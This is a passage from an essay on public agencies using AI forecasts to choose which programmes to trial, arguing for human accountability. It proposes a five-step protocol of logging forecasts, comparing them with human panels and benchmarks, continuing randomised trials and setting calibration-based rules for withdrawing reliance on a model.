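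Public decisions also need someone who can answer for them. A school that loses its funding can ask an official for reasons, and an auditor can check them. A model can always produce reasons, but Bickley cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning that such output creates "illusions of understanding", in which people overestimate what anyone has understood. If the company has changed or retired the model by the time of the audit, nobody can put the question to the same model again. However good the forecast, a named official has to be able to defend the decision from the evidence, the costs and the government's priorities, without relying on the fact that an AI recommended it.

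### A protocol for an agency

An agency could deal with most of these objections by treating its AI system like a new adviser and keeping track of its record. This routine has five parts.

1. **Log each forecast before the decision.** Record the exact question, the planned sample size, the model version, the date, the mean and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Add the estimated cost and the name of the official who will decide. Put the same questions to an open-weight model and keep a copy of it, so that an auditor can repeat at least part of the exercise.
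2. **Ask a human panel the same questions.** Ten people are enough to get most of the benefit of averaging. They should answer before they see the AI's forecasts, and the agency should correct both sets of forecasts for past exaggeration.
3. **Add simple benchmarks.** These include a forecast of no effect, the average of earlier trials and, as Batistoni and colleagues recommend, the raw estimate from the pilot if there is one.
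4. **Keep running trials.** Most should go to programmes where the value of a trial is highest compared with its price. The agency should choose a few others at random, including some that the AI ranked low, because trials of its favourites can never reveal a good programme that it rejected.
5. **Set the rule for withdrawing reliance in advance.** The agency could, for example, stop using the AI to rank programmes if its errors are no smaller than those of the best benchmark, or if too many results fall outside its intervals.

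Such a rule works better with more trials. The agency should apply it to the original intervals for reported results, which include sampling noise. Suppose the agency stops relying on a model if at least eight of 20 results fall outside its 80% intervals. A well-calibrated model would fail this test only about 3% of the time. But a model whose intervals contain only 60% of results would fail just 58% of the time, so the agency would often keep a badly overconfident model. If the agency instead used 40 trials and rejected models with at least 13 misses, it would catch the overconfident model 87% of the time and wrongly reject a well-calibrated one 4% of the time. Few agencies run 40 trials in a model's lifetime, so most would have to pool their logs.

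A new version of the model should go back to giving only suggestions and starting estimates. The agency can't test it on the old questions, because the new version may have been trained on the results. The agency can run both versions on the next trials until the new one has its own track record.
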